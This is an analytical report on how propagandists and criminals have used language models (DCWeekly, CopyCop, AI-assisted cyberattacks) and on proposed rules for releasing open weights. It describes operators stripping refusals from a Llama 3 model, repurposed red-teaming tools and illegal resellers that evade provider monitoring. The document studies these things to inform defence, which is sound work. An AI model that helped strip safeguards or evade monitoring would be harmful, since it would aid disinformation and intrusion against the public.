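The lead over freely available models was short. In August, four months after Anthropic's announcement, Z.ai was advertising the thousands of flaws its open-weight GLM-5.3 had found. By November the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Those tests used simulated networks with stronger security than the ones the institute had used in the spring. At that time, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, Mythos Preview could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own. The November test measured break-ins, not the discovery of new flaws, so it does not show that Kimi would find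 everything on Anthropic's list. By that measure, the head start lasted about seven months. At the end of that period, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch.

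## What propagandists and criminals have done with language models

Researchers who stand in for an attacker have to guess what the attacker wants and how they will try to get it. By 2026, enough real operations were known to test some of these guesses. The best-documented operation is DCWeekly, a Russian-linked news site whose operators began using AI in September 2023, which let researchers compare its output before and after the change. The evidence on criminal use is more limited, and most of it comes from companies and agencies that describe cases without publishing their data.

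### Attackers usually take the cheaper route

Security researchers worried about unrealistic attackers before GPT-2 existed. Many were studying adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err, such as a photograph altered too slightly for people to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that more than fifty papers on defences had assumed much the same attacker, who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face that restriction and found no compelling example.

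An attacker who wants a self-driving car to crash can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Yet a common justification for this research was that an attacker could add small marks to the sign to make the car misread it. Criminals who did have to fool a classifier also used simple methods. People who illegally streamed boxing matches got past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, which they could do because their viewers would put up with a poor image.

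In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for criminals who used the methods in research papers. Many published attacks compute gradients, which show how each small change to an input would change a model's output. The team found no such case in the AI Incident Database. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which could not confidently classify 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team examined a few of the others closely and found tricks known for decades.

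That sample could not settle the question because it contained only pages the detector was unsure about. A page built with gradients might have fooled the detector completely and so been left out. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that nobody has concrete evidence of such an attack, and adds that outsiders normally cannot see inside a deployed intrusion detector to compute its gradients.

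A detector is also rarely the only obstacle. Facebook's spam defences have several layers, and the first ones block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn how the system works by sending it many queries. Few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, whereas companies use it as part of a larger system. A propagandist with a good text generator would therefore still need accounts that behave like real people's.

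This criticism applies only partly to text generators. Propagandists don't need gradients, but they need a steady supply of text, and a language model may be the cheapest way to get it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) compares the cost of writing posts by hand with the cost of generating them. If staff earn w an hour and each writes L_h posts an hour, n posts cost n × w / L_h. With a model, only a share p of the output is usable, so staff have to review n / p posts to find n good ones. If each reviews L_r posts an hour and each post costs c to generate, the total is (n / p) × (w / L_r + c).

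When c is negligible, the model is cheaper if L_r / L_h is greater than 1 / p. For example, if one post in five is usable, a reviewer must check more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. Goldstein and colleagues thought some campaigns would probably meet this condition. An operator who doesn't check the posts saves more, but will publish the model's mistakes.

### How a researcher differs from an attacker

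Researchers and criminals may be skilled at different things. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. The contest counted queries but not working time. A criminal who pays wages might prefer the third-placed team's method, and Apruzzese and colleagues argue that threat models should include the cost of human labour. Of the 88 papers they found on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted labour.

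Researchers also have to produce something new, while attackers can keep using methods that already work. The NYU team had a language model write new encryption code for each victim, but criminals mostly kept their existing programs.

An attacker's aims can be hard to guess. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes Operation Overload, a campaign that emails its own fakes to hundreds of news and fact-checking organisations and asks them to investigate. The operators apparently want publicity, even from people debunking them, so a better detector might not bother them much. The Grover team, by contrast, assumed that fake news has to look real to readers and to the platform checking it.

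Most attackers can tolerate more failure than a researcher can. A spammer may make a good living from a method that works one time in a thousand, even though it would make a poor paper. Attackers can also be careless in ways that would embarrass an academic team. DCWeekly's operators, for example, published articles that still contained the model's remarks to them.

Being caught matters more to some attackers than to others. A covert foreign operation can replace websites it loses. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study covering Taiwan and India, found that Indian creators of political content often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. They wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them. A researcher who assumes that all propagandists are covert and deceptive would overlook these creators, and detecting machine-written text does little to counter propaganda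 openly made with AI.

### Predictions that real cases can test

Rowan Zellers expected serious adversaries to train their own generators. If that is right, well-funded propagandists should not need models built by others. The Grover paper also held that propagandists care more about controlling content than about fluency, so they should be willing to accept clumsier text to get that control.

OpenAI in 2019 and Goldstein and colleagues in 2023 expected that easier tools would bring in people with little technical skill. Goldstein and colleagues gave the example of fake profile pictures, which became common in influence operations after websites began producing them on demand. Evidence for this prediction has to include newcomers, because established groups will also use easy tools.

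Goldstein and colleagues were less certain than Zellers about investment. They thought a determined state might build a model specifically for propaganda, but would have little reason to if short, simple posts were enough. They also predicted that campaigns would become harder to discover, because investigators had caught many earlier ones by finding the same wording in different places.

### DCWeekly before and after AI

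DCWeekly posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Before the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, the Clemson team had quietly downloaded a nearly complete record of its posts. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

Until 20 September the site copied its stories almost word for word, mainly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. After that date the wording was new, but researchers could often match a story to one published elsewhere the same day with the same facts, quotations and pictures. Many of the originals came from Fox News or Russian state media. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leaked remarks revealed some of the model's instructions, such as to be cynical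 about NATO and the US government, or to favour Republicans. The operators also had the model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

After it began using AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with an earlier, busier period, because output had slumped in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the effect. They could not rule out other changes inside the operation. Hamas also attacked Israel less than three weeks after the switch, and the war may have increased output by giving the site more news to take from other outlets.

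The evidence that AI broadened the site's coverage is weaker than Wack and colleagues suggest. They used software to estimate how much of each article dealt with each of 28 topics, and calculated the article's entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero when an article has a single topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even. The average rose about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45, though they call the new figure "almost twice" as high. The measure also covers only the mixture within each article, so a site that published one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would score zero. The site's change of sources, from a few highly partisan sites to outlets that covered more subjects, is better evidence of breadth.

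To measure persuasion, the team randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 Americans. Readers said how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Readers of articles from either period agreed with the claims much more than people who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site almost equally credible in both periods.

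Professional writers at other outlets wrote the older articles, so this is a respectable result for a language model. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) had already found in a survey experiment that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive propaganda. The DCWeekly survey extends that finding to text that real operators chose to publish. It doesn't establish that the campaign changed many minds, because the researchers paid people to read articles they might never have opened otherwise.

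Most of the rewritten articles were probably there to make the site look like a working newspaper, so that it could pass off more than a dozen invented stories as news. One of these stories claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated the claim.

The prediction that AI would make campaigns harder to discover was partly correct. After the operation switched from copying articles to rewriting them with a model, investigators could no longer find the originals by searching for the wording. But they could still match the pictures, and the model's stray remarks revealed more about the operation than copied text had.

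### CopyCop's move to downloaded weights

Recorded Future (2024), a company that sells intelligence on security threats, named a larger network of fake news sites CopyCop. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, the network shared infrastructure with DCWeekly, so the two cases are not independent evidence. DCWeekly's reported owner is John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. He has denied that the sites belong to a Russian influence operation.

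CopyCop at one point published more than 19,000 articles a month, or over 4,000 a week. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that in 2016 the 400 staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week at their busiest. The comparison overstates CopyCop's advantage, since the Agency's staff made memes and ran fake personas while CopyCop mostly rewrote the news.

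Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that CopyCop's operators very likely stopped using commercial services and now run a model on their own servers. The model appears to be a version of Meta's Llama 3, with eight billion weights, that somebody else had altered so that it would not refuse requests. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, helped pay for the servers. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles so that he could fine-tune Western models on them.

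The change freed CopyCop's operators from the supervision of companies such as OpenAI but left them with a less dependable model. Removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions, and articles on CopyCop's sites included messages requesting clarification or mentioning the model's knowledge cutoff date.

Few people seem to have read most of the output. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that social media users had shared almost none of CopyCop's new AI-written articles, and that humans had probably written the stories aimed at particular politicians. CopyCop set up more than 300 sites between January and September 2025, but only six of the 35 aimed at Americans had carried original fabrications or been mentioned on social media. CyberScoop reported that Meta also saw few real users share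 the fake outlets run by Doppelganger, another Russian campaign that had experimented with AI.

CopyCop's targeted stories regularly reached large audiences, with help from sympathetic influencers. AI gave the network plenty of cheap background material and let it publish in languages such as Swahili and Turkish, but the documented successes owed more to the people who invented the stories and those who spread them than to AI.

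### Attackers using the defenders' tools

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Three of its staff explained the finding in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers.

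These tools came from red teaming, in which security staff look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. Their developers had built something close to a threat model in Zellers's sense, a working attacker for defenders to practise against, and real attackers began using it. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent tool, Artex, in a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI said both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

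The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. But the tools worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. They also generated conspicuous network activity, so defenders could easily detect them, though the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier. It thought that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Many organisations don't follow such practice, and an attacker who can search thousands of networks cheaply will find more of them.

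Developers cannot recall an open model, but a provider can cut off a reseller's accounts. The provider has to find those accounts first, and the reseller's customers never appear under their own names. A developer that counts only the customers it has approved will therefore overestimate how much control monitored access provides.

Three weeks before this announcement, the head of the NCSC had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents to come. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that defenders were then finding a surge of flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number attackers exploited. The two statements are about different things, so they don't contradict each other. But victims take time to notice and report an attack, so an agency can truthfully say it has not seen a rise when one is already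 under way.

### How the predictions have fared

CopyCop counts against the prediction that serious adversaries will train their own generators. A military intelligence agency reportedly funded it, yet it used OpenAI's model and then a free one. OpenAI's threat model for gpt-oss included an attacker who might spend millions of dollars on retraining. Dougan's plan to fine-tune a Western model on Russian news was far more modest.

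Chinese propagandists also used a foreign model, ChatGPT, even though by 2025 Chinese companies were publishing strong models that they could have run without OpenAI's knowledge. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes a campaign, which OpenAI named "Sneer Review", whose operators had ChatGPT write comments attacking a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party, and then an article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash.

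The known propagandists depended on models that others supplied. In that respect, Zellers's argument that withholding a model makes no difference to serious adversaries is wrong about them, although withholding any single model would have achieved little once they had several to choose from. The argument may still be right about state agencies that nobody has caught.

The documented cases support the prediction about control. DCWeekly's operators gave detailed instructions on slant, and CopyCop's accepted a less reliable model that would write what they wanted. However, CopyCop's operators may have switched models mainly to avoid being cut off, and by then even free models wrote fluently, so choosing control meant giving up little fluency. Both operations got control by changing the slant of real articles, which the Grover team had not studied, rather than by inventing articles to fit a headline.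 A rewritten article may contain few false statements, so fact-checking it would reveal little.

Ease of use clearly affected when propagandists adopted language models. DCWeekly launched in its current form in June 2021, when anyone could already download the full GPT-2, yet its operators were still copying and pasting more than two years later. They switched to language models only after companies had begun selling ones that follow plain instructions. This supports the view that GPT-2 would do little harm, and it suggests that the months OpenAI spent holding the model back mattered less than either side supposed.

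So far, the evidence that AI helps established groups get more done is stronger than the evidence that easy-to-use tools have brought in unskilled newcomers. An investigator at Alethea, which sells disinformation detection, told Axios that AI had lowered costs enough for many more firms to offer influence campaigns for hire (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). The person behind the JADEPUFFER extortion attack may have been an amateur. But DCWeekly's operators were already running a propaganda site when they started using AI, and the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

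### Who gets caught, and who does the counting

AI companies' misuse reports cover only their own users. OpenAI could have seen DCWeekly's requests in 2023, but not those the operators later ran on their own servers. If a company then reported fewer Russian campaigns, readers might credit its enforcement when the propagandists had only switched to open-weight models. Anthropic's reports of extortion with Claude have the same limit, and Google's analysts can describe only the malware they find.

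The groups that investigators catch are also more careless than the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all groups are careful, and that investigators catch 5% of the careful groups and 60% of the careless ones. Careful groups would then make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60), or about 8%, of the known cases. CopyCop is an example of a careless group. Recorded Future identified its models partly from errors left in articles and partly from a computer script that Dougan showed on French television. A more careful group using the same models might still be undetected.

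This bias affects some predictions more than others. A state agency with a private model and a competent editor is the kind of adversary Zellers had in mind, and also the kind least likely to appear in a report. The known cases are better evidence about whether easy-to-use models drew in many careless and unskilled people, because such people leave more traces and investigators should have noticed a large influx.

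*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed allegedly real-world attacks on machine learning, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. Academics had carried out some of these without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. PromptLock, the NYU prototype that ESET mistook for criminal malware, would also have stayed on record as a real attack if its developers had not come forward.

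The organisations that count these cases have interests of their own. Recorded Future's report on CopyCop recommends the company's products to its readers, and AI companies decide which of their own cases to publish. Such interests don't make a report false, and other organisations have broadly confirmed Recorded Future's account of CopyCop. But interests do affect which cases become public, and so do budgets. By August 2025 the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence campaigns, according to Axios. A fall in the number of known campaigns after that could mean that fewer people were looking.

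## Rules proposed for deciding on release

Since 2019, developers have almost always decided who could have their models, and several have said they should not decide alone. Proposals to share or limit that power range from a vote by reviewers to laws with large fines, but nearly all leave the final decision with the developer.

### Two proposals from 2019

Rowan Zellers, writing in The Gradient, called the Grover team's vetting of applicants "far from ideal", because the next group to build a larger generator might choose different rules. Zellers wanted norms that encouraged full reproducibility but discouraged people from publishing attacks before defences existed. Under one scheme Zellers suggested, a team would upload its work to a site such as OpenReview, where researchers review one another's papers. Other researchers would study the code of a smaller model, and reviewers would vote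 on whether to release the weights to the public.

The vote would have bound only teams that agreed to it, since anyone could post weights elsewhere. Voters would also have had to judge a large model on the basis of a small one. Zellers acknowledged that the rough proposal had unsolved problems. Two months later, with those problems still unsolved, the Grover team ended its vetting by its own decision.

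In its final report on GPT-2, OpenAI made three recommendations to other developers. The first was to build frameworks for weighing benefits against harms, with help from other disciplines, because OpenAI had found this difficult to do before publication.

The second was to let outsiders help analyze the risks. OpenAI published its agreement with research partners as a template, though Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that no standard contract would suit everyone. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some organizations do with genetic data. They also warned that each additional partner makes a leak more likely, and that private sharing could hurt researchers who lack the computing power to train their own models.

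The third recommendation was that laboratories talk to one another before publishing. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know whether or how soon others would publish something similar, and it later learned little about how most attempts to replicate the model were progressing. A developer needs this information because holding a model back achieves little if a rival is about to release an equivalent.

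These recommendations were not binding on anyone, including OpenAI. When the final report appeared in November 2019, OpenAI had been working with the Partnership on AI since June on a project about publication norms.

### Publication guidance and a review board

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) gives advice to three groups. Researchers should report what their work adds, what harm might follow and how much computing power they used, and should make such discussion routine. Heads of laboratories should look for possible harm early, while a project can still change, and praise people who point it out. Conferences and journals should check that authors have thought about harm, and should set up a separate review for papers that may be too dangerous to publish.

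Under the guidance, authors should focus on the capability their own work adds, so that they don't all repeat the same general warnings. But even a small improvement, according to the guidance, can be enough to bring a harmful technology into wide use. The separate review would handle such cases and could delay or withhold a paper. The guidance is voluntary, however, and the Partnership on AI acknowledged that AI researchers sometimes bypass peer review.

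A year later, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, proposed a standing board to review researchers' access to large models. They objected to each developer setting its own policy, because one careless release could harm everybody and because developers were separately relearning the same lessons. Under their plan, a developer would announce which models it will share, and a researcher would submit a short proposal describing the study, the access needed and how to manage the risks. At least three board members, including the developer, would review the proposal and recommend approving, rejecting or deferring it. The developer would then decide and could overrule the board, but the research community would know if it did. Norms would develop from these decisions, much as case law develops from court rulings.

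The board would have had no say over models that were already public. GPT-4chan became known a few weeks after the board was proposed. Yannic Kilcher had built it from weights that anybody could download, and Percy Liang could respond only with a public statement. Ten months after the proposal, a Stanford team that included Liang made its own assessment of Alpaca's risks and published the data and code. After OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that such decisions still rest "solely on the judgment of their developers".

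### The NeurIPS safeguards question

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with every paper. Question 11 of the 2026 version asks whether the authors have safeguards for the responsible release of models with a high risk of misuse, such as usage guidelines or restrictions on access. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and may add a sentence or two of justification.

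The conference rejects any paper that lacks the checklist, but answering "no" to a question on it is generally not grounds for rejection. Reviewers consider the answers along with everything else. If they suspect a breach of the conference's code of ethics, they can refer the paper to ethics reviewers, who may comment but cannot reject it. NeurIPS (2026) lets its programme chairs reject a paper on ethical grounds "in extreme cases", whatever its scientific quality. Penalties for breaking the code include revoking a publication and informing the authors' institutions.

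These powers are real, but authors can easily satisfy the question. A "best faith effort" is enough, and usage guidelines count as a safeguard even though nobody can enforce them on downloaded copies. The conference also accepts papers that are already public, so authors may have released the weights months before a reviewer reads their answer. The wording on the related question about harm to society has become weaker. NeurIPS (2022) told authors who identified possible harms that they "should" also discuss remedies such as restricted release, while the 2026 checklist says they "could".

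In 2024 NeurIPS tested a language model that compared papers with the checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) explains that only the authors saw the results, so the trial helped honest authors without exposing dishonest ones. The main language-technology conferences are stricter about honesty. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, a misleading answer can lead to rejection, and the answers appear with every accepted paper. NeurIPS also publishes the answers, so readers can at least compare them with what the authors released.

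Conference rules influence academics, who need publications for their careers. A company can publish weights without submitting a paper to anyone.

### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most influential method for judging a particular release. The method has six steps, adapted from threat modelling in computer security, and estimates the marginal risk of intentional misuse from an open-weight release. The paper's 25 authors include Liang and staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, three organisations that have published or hosted open models.

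Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a good text generator but is worried about propaganda. It first identifies the threat by naming the attackers, their resources and their method. "Propaganda" is too vague, since a group that floods forums with comments needs different things from one that runs a fake newspaper. The company chooses a more specific threat, a covert news site like DCWeekly, with a small staff and rented servers. Such a site needs a steady supply of slanted articles to make its invented stories look credible.

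Next, the company describes the risk that exists without open models. DCWeekly copied thousands of articles before it used any AI, and then used a commercial model from OpenAI. Third, the company lists existing defences. AI providers can close the site's accounts, investigators can match its pictures with the originals and trace its servers, and social media companies can look for accounts that act together.

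The fourth step, finding evidence of marginal risk, depends on what the company compares its model with. DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it adopted AI, so suppose a site can produce 100 articles a day by copying and 240 with a model. If account closures force its staff back to copying a quarter of the time, the site averages 0.75 × 240 + 0.25 × 100 = 205 articles a day with a commercial model. With weights on its own server, it can publish 240 every day. The release adds 140 articles a day compared with copying, 35 compared with the commercial model, and none if the site can already download an equally good model.

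Those figures measure output, but harm depends on whether people read it. Social media users shared almost none of CopyCop's routine AI-written articles, so even 140 more a day might do little damage. Open weights also let propagandists alter the model so that it never refuses, though CopyCop's altered model was less dependable.

In the fifth step, the company asks how easily others could defend against the added risk. Closing accounts would no longer work. Kapoor and colleagues cite Grover as a model that improves defence, but a detector trained on the public model's text would probably fail once the propagandists had fine-tuned their copy. Investigators could still trace servers and expose invented stories.

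Finally, the company states its uncertainties and assumptions. Most of its evidence comes from propagandists who were caught because they were careless, and a better model might write articles that people do share. The evidence from DCWeekly and CopyCop suggests that the marginal risk from this kind of site is small, and close to zero if similar weights are already public. The company would have to repeat this analysis for fraud, hacking and every other serious misuse.

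Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to assess seven earlier studies, each of a different misuse, and found six incomplete. The study of disinformation did not cover existing defences or give evidence of marginal risk. In two preliminary assessments of their own, they judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models had already caused documented harm and run on ordinary phones and laptops. They judged it low for software that searches automatically for security flaws.

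The second judgement was soon out of date. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had automated such searches with an open model, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By August 2026 Z.ai was advertising that its open-weight GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,000 flaws. Developers therefore have to redo an assessment for each new model, even if the misuse and the attackers are the same.

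The framework is voluntary, and whoever carries out the analysis chooses the threats and the baseline. It has still spread widely. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, repeats the six steps, and OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied on marginal risk to justify open-weight releases.

### Objections to marginal risk

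One objection to the framework is that the baseline can rise, as it did with gpt-oss and Inkling, so that small increases in risk add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk. Defenders can reply that the framework was only meant to measure the effect of one release. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that it is not a complete method for deciding on release. A developer can use both the framework and a fixed limit, as OpenAI did when it compared gpt-oss with its rivals and also tested it against a fixed threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

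Another objection is that a developer could easily read a lack of evidence as permission to publish. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk of several misuses, and *Beyond the Binary* warns that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse is not evidence of safety. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by saying that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong and by asking analysts to state their assumptions. They could also say that without some demand for evidence, anybody could block a release by imagining a harm. These answers defend the framework well as a way of organising research, but they are less convincing as a reason to publish weights, because new evidence of harm may arrive when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

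Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method ignores misuses nobody has thought of, and that it does not weigh risks against benefits or consider the downsides of keeping a model closed. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison made at release doesn't establish how much harm people could do later. They want developers to test again whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes. Repeating the tests after publication can improve the next decision and warn defenders.

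### Tiers, audits and zones

*Beyond the Binary*, published in July 2025 by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tiered openness. Developers would publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks, and more capable models would face stricter conditions. In high-stakes fields, some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. The researchers want safety institutes to help set the thresholds and governments to regulate use, but they do not say how capable a model must be to fall into each tier, so the proposal can't yet bind anyone.

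The same researchers criticised OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss for relying on a standard that keeps changing and on internal rules, "without external oversight". The point about oversight is slightly overstated, because three outside reviewers had examined OpenAI's methods, though none of them could have stopped the release.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes safeguards ranging from customer checks to keeping the riskiest weights private. The institute's researchers consider two especially important, one of which is removing dangerous material from the training data, though they call their ratings best guesses. In an experiment with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removing this material was more than ten times as effective against later malicious training as defences added to a finished model. Tse and colleagues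 point out that, even after such filtering, a model can still use dangerous information that somebody supplies in a prompt or through a search tool.

The other is a full-access audit, in which an outside evaluator gets the weights and can retrain the model. The UK AI Security Institute calls testing after adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before an open-weight release. OpenAI did this testing itself on gpt-oss. The institute's recommendations are advice, and a developer can release a model without an audit.

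Tse and colleagues, from Z.ai and Concordia AI, turn these ideas into a decision rule with three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if people strip out the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer releases in stages, limits access to vetted researchers or approved users, or offers the model online while it considers publishing the weights.
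- In the red zone, the model has crossed a limit for a danger such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release.

A model's zone depends on what it could do after the worst alterations, who could use it and in what settings, and how well society could withstand the harm. Because anyone can use open weights, Tse and colleagues consider four groups of users, from ordinary people with ready-made tools to teams with resources similar to the developer's.

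The framework gives no formula for combining these factors, and different developers are expected to reach different conclusions about the same model. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. That is sensible for a small model, but when closed models improve quickly, an open model can fall well behind them and still be dangerous. The red limits are meant to catch such cases, but they work only if the developer applies them honestly.

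Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely, and finally published the weights. The company made each of those decisions itself. It helped write the framework, which suggests that it may follow the rules again, but the framework is voluntary.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Open-source developers are exempt from some of its paperwork unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published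 in July 2025. *Beyond the Binary* explains that the code stresses safeguards before release and clear warnings to later users because developers can't easily monitor open weights.

In July 2025 *Beyond the Binary* found no enforceable American rules specifically for open-weight models. Several states have since passed laws on advanced AI that apply whether or not a developer publishes weights. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the rules in New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes those in Illinois.

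| Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents | European Commission can enforce these duties since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
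| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights. The state laws mainly require large developers to write and publish their own safety rules. That helps outsiders notice when a developer breaks its rules, but a company with weak rules can follow them and still publish a dangerous model. New York's law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it would not apply to a university team like the one that built Grover.

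The European Commission has stronger powers. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August 2026. A fine may deter the next release, but a sales ban does not affect copies people have already downloaded. Many of the leading open-weight models come from China, whose 2023 rules dealt mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

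Most of the researchers' proposals are therefore still voluntary in most places. No law in the table sets a shared capability level above which weights must stay private, and only Illinois has set a date for mandatory independent audits.

### Who must prove what

Kapoor and colleagues call for evidence that a release adds risk, while *Beyond the Binary* calls for evidence that the developer can manage it. The choice between these rules matters most when nobody has good evidence. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, s the probability that more testing would reveal the danger, H the harm that releasing the model would add, and D the benefit lost by waiting. Delay is worthwhile if s × p × H is greater than D. If p is 1% and s is 50%, H must be more than 200 times D to justify a delay.

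People who favour prompt release can argue that p is low, that the tests are too poor to reveal much, or that release would add little harm beyond that of rivals' models. All three arguments were reasonable for Grover, but they are harder to make about models that can break into company networks unaided. There is also a practical reason to put the burden of proof on the developer of such a model. Until release, nobody else can test it without the developer's permission, so critics can't produce the evidence that the marginal-risk framework requires of them.

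### Whether one developer may decide alone

If ten developers have equally dangerous models and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging its own safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The other developers cannot undo a release by withholding their own models. This is the best argument for shared rules, and it also shows why a review board is weak if the developer can ignore its advice.

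Giving outsiders a veto creates other problems. Liang and colleagues thought the public would distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without them might achieve little and lose touch with reality. Governments can enforce a decision, but officials may act without publishing their reasons, as they did when the United States briefly restricted Anthropic's models. A workable veto would need published criteria and a way to appeal, and none of these proposals for open weights yet provides both.

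### What restriction costs independent research

Kapoor and colleagues say that companies have undermined reproducibility by regularly retiring closed models. Safety filters can also hinder research, such as simulations of how people behave online, including how they insult one another. Tracing a model's biases to their source requires the training data as well as the weights.

In its code of ethics, NeurIPS tells authors to put safeguards on high-risk models and also to make code and weights accessible for outside scrutiny. These demands can conflict, but vetted access can meet both for researchers who pass the vetting. Vetting tends to favour people with well-known employers and time for paperwork. Liang and colleagues suggest letting researchers work with the weights on computers the developer controls. This would protect the weights better than sending out copies and would help academics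 who can't afford the hardware, but the developer could watch its critics at work and end their access.

The Grover team, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each set up their own system for deciding who could use a restricted model, so a researcher who wanted to compare several models had to apply to each organization. In 2019, OpenAI suggested vetting people once for many models, which would spare researchers much of that work without making any model public.
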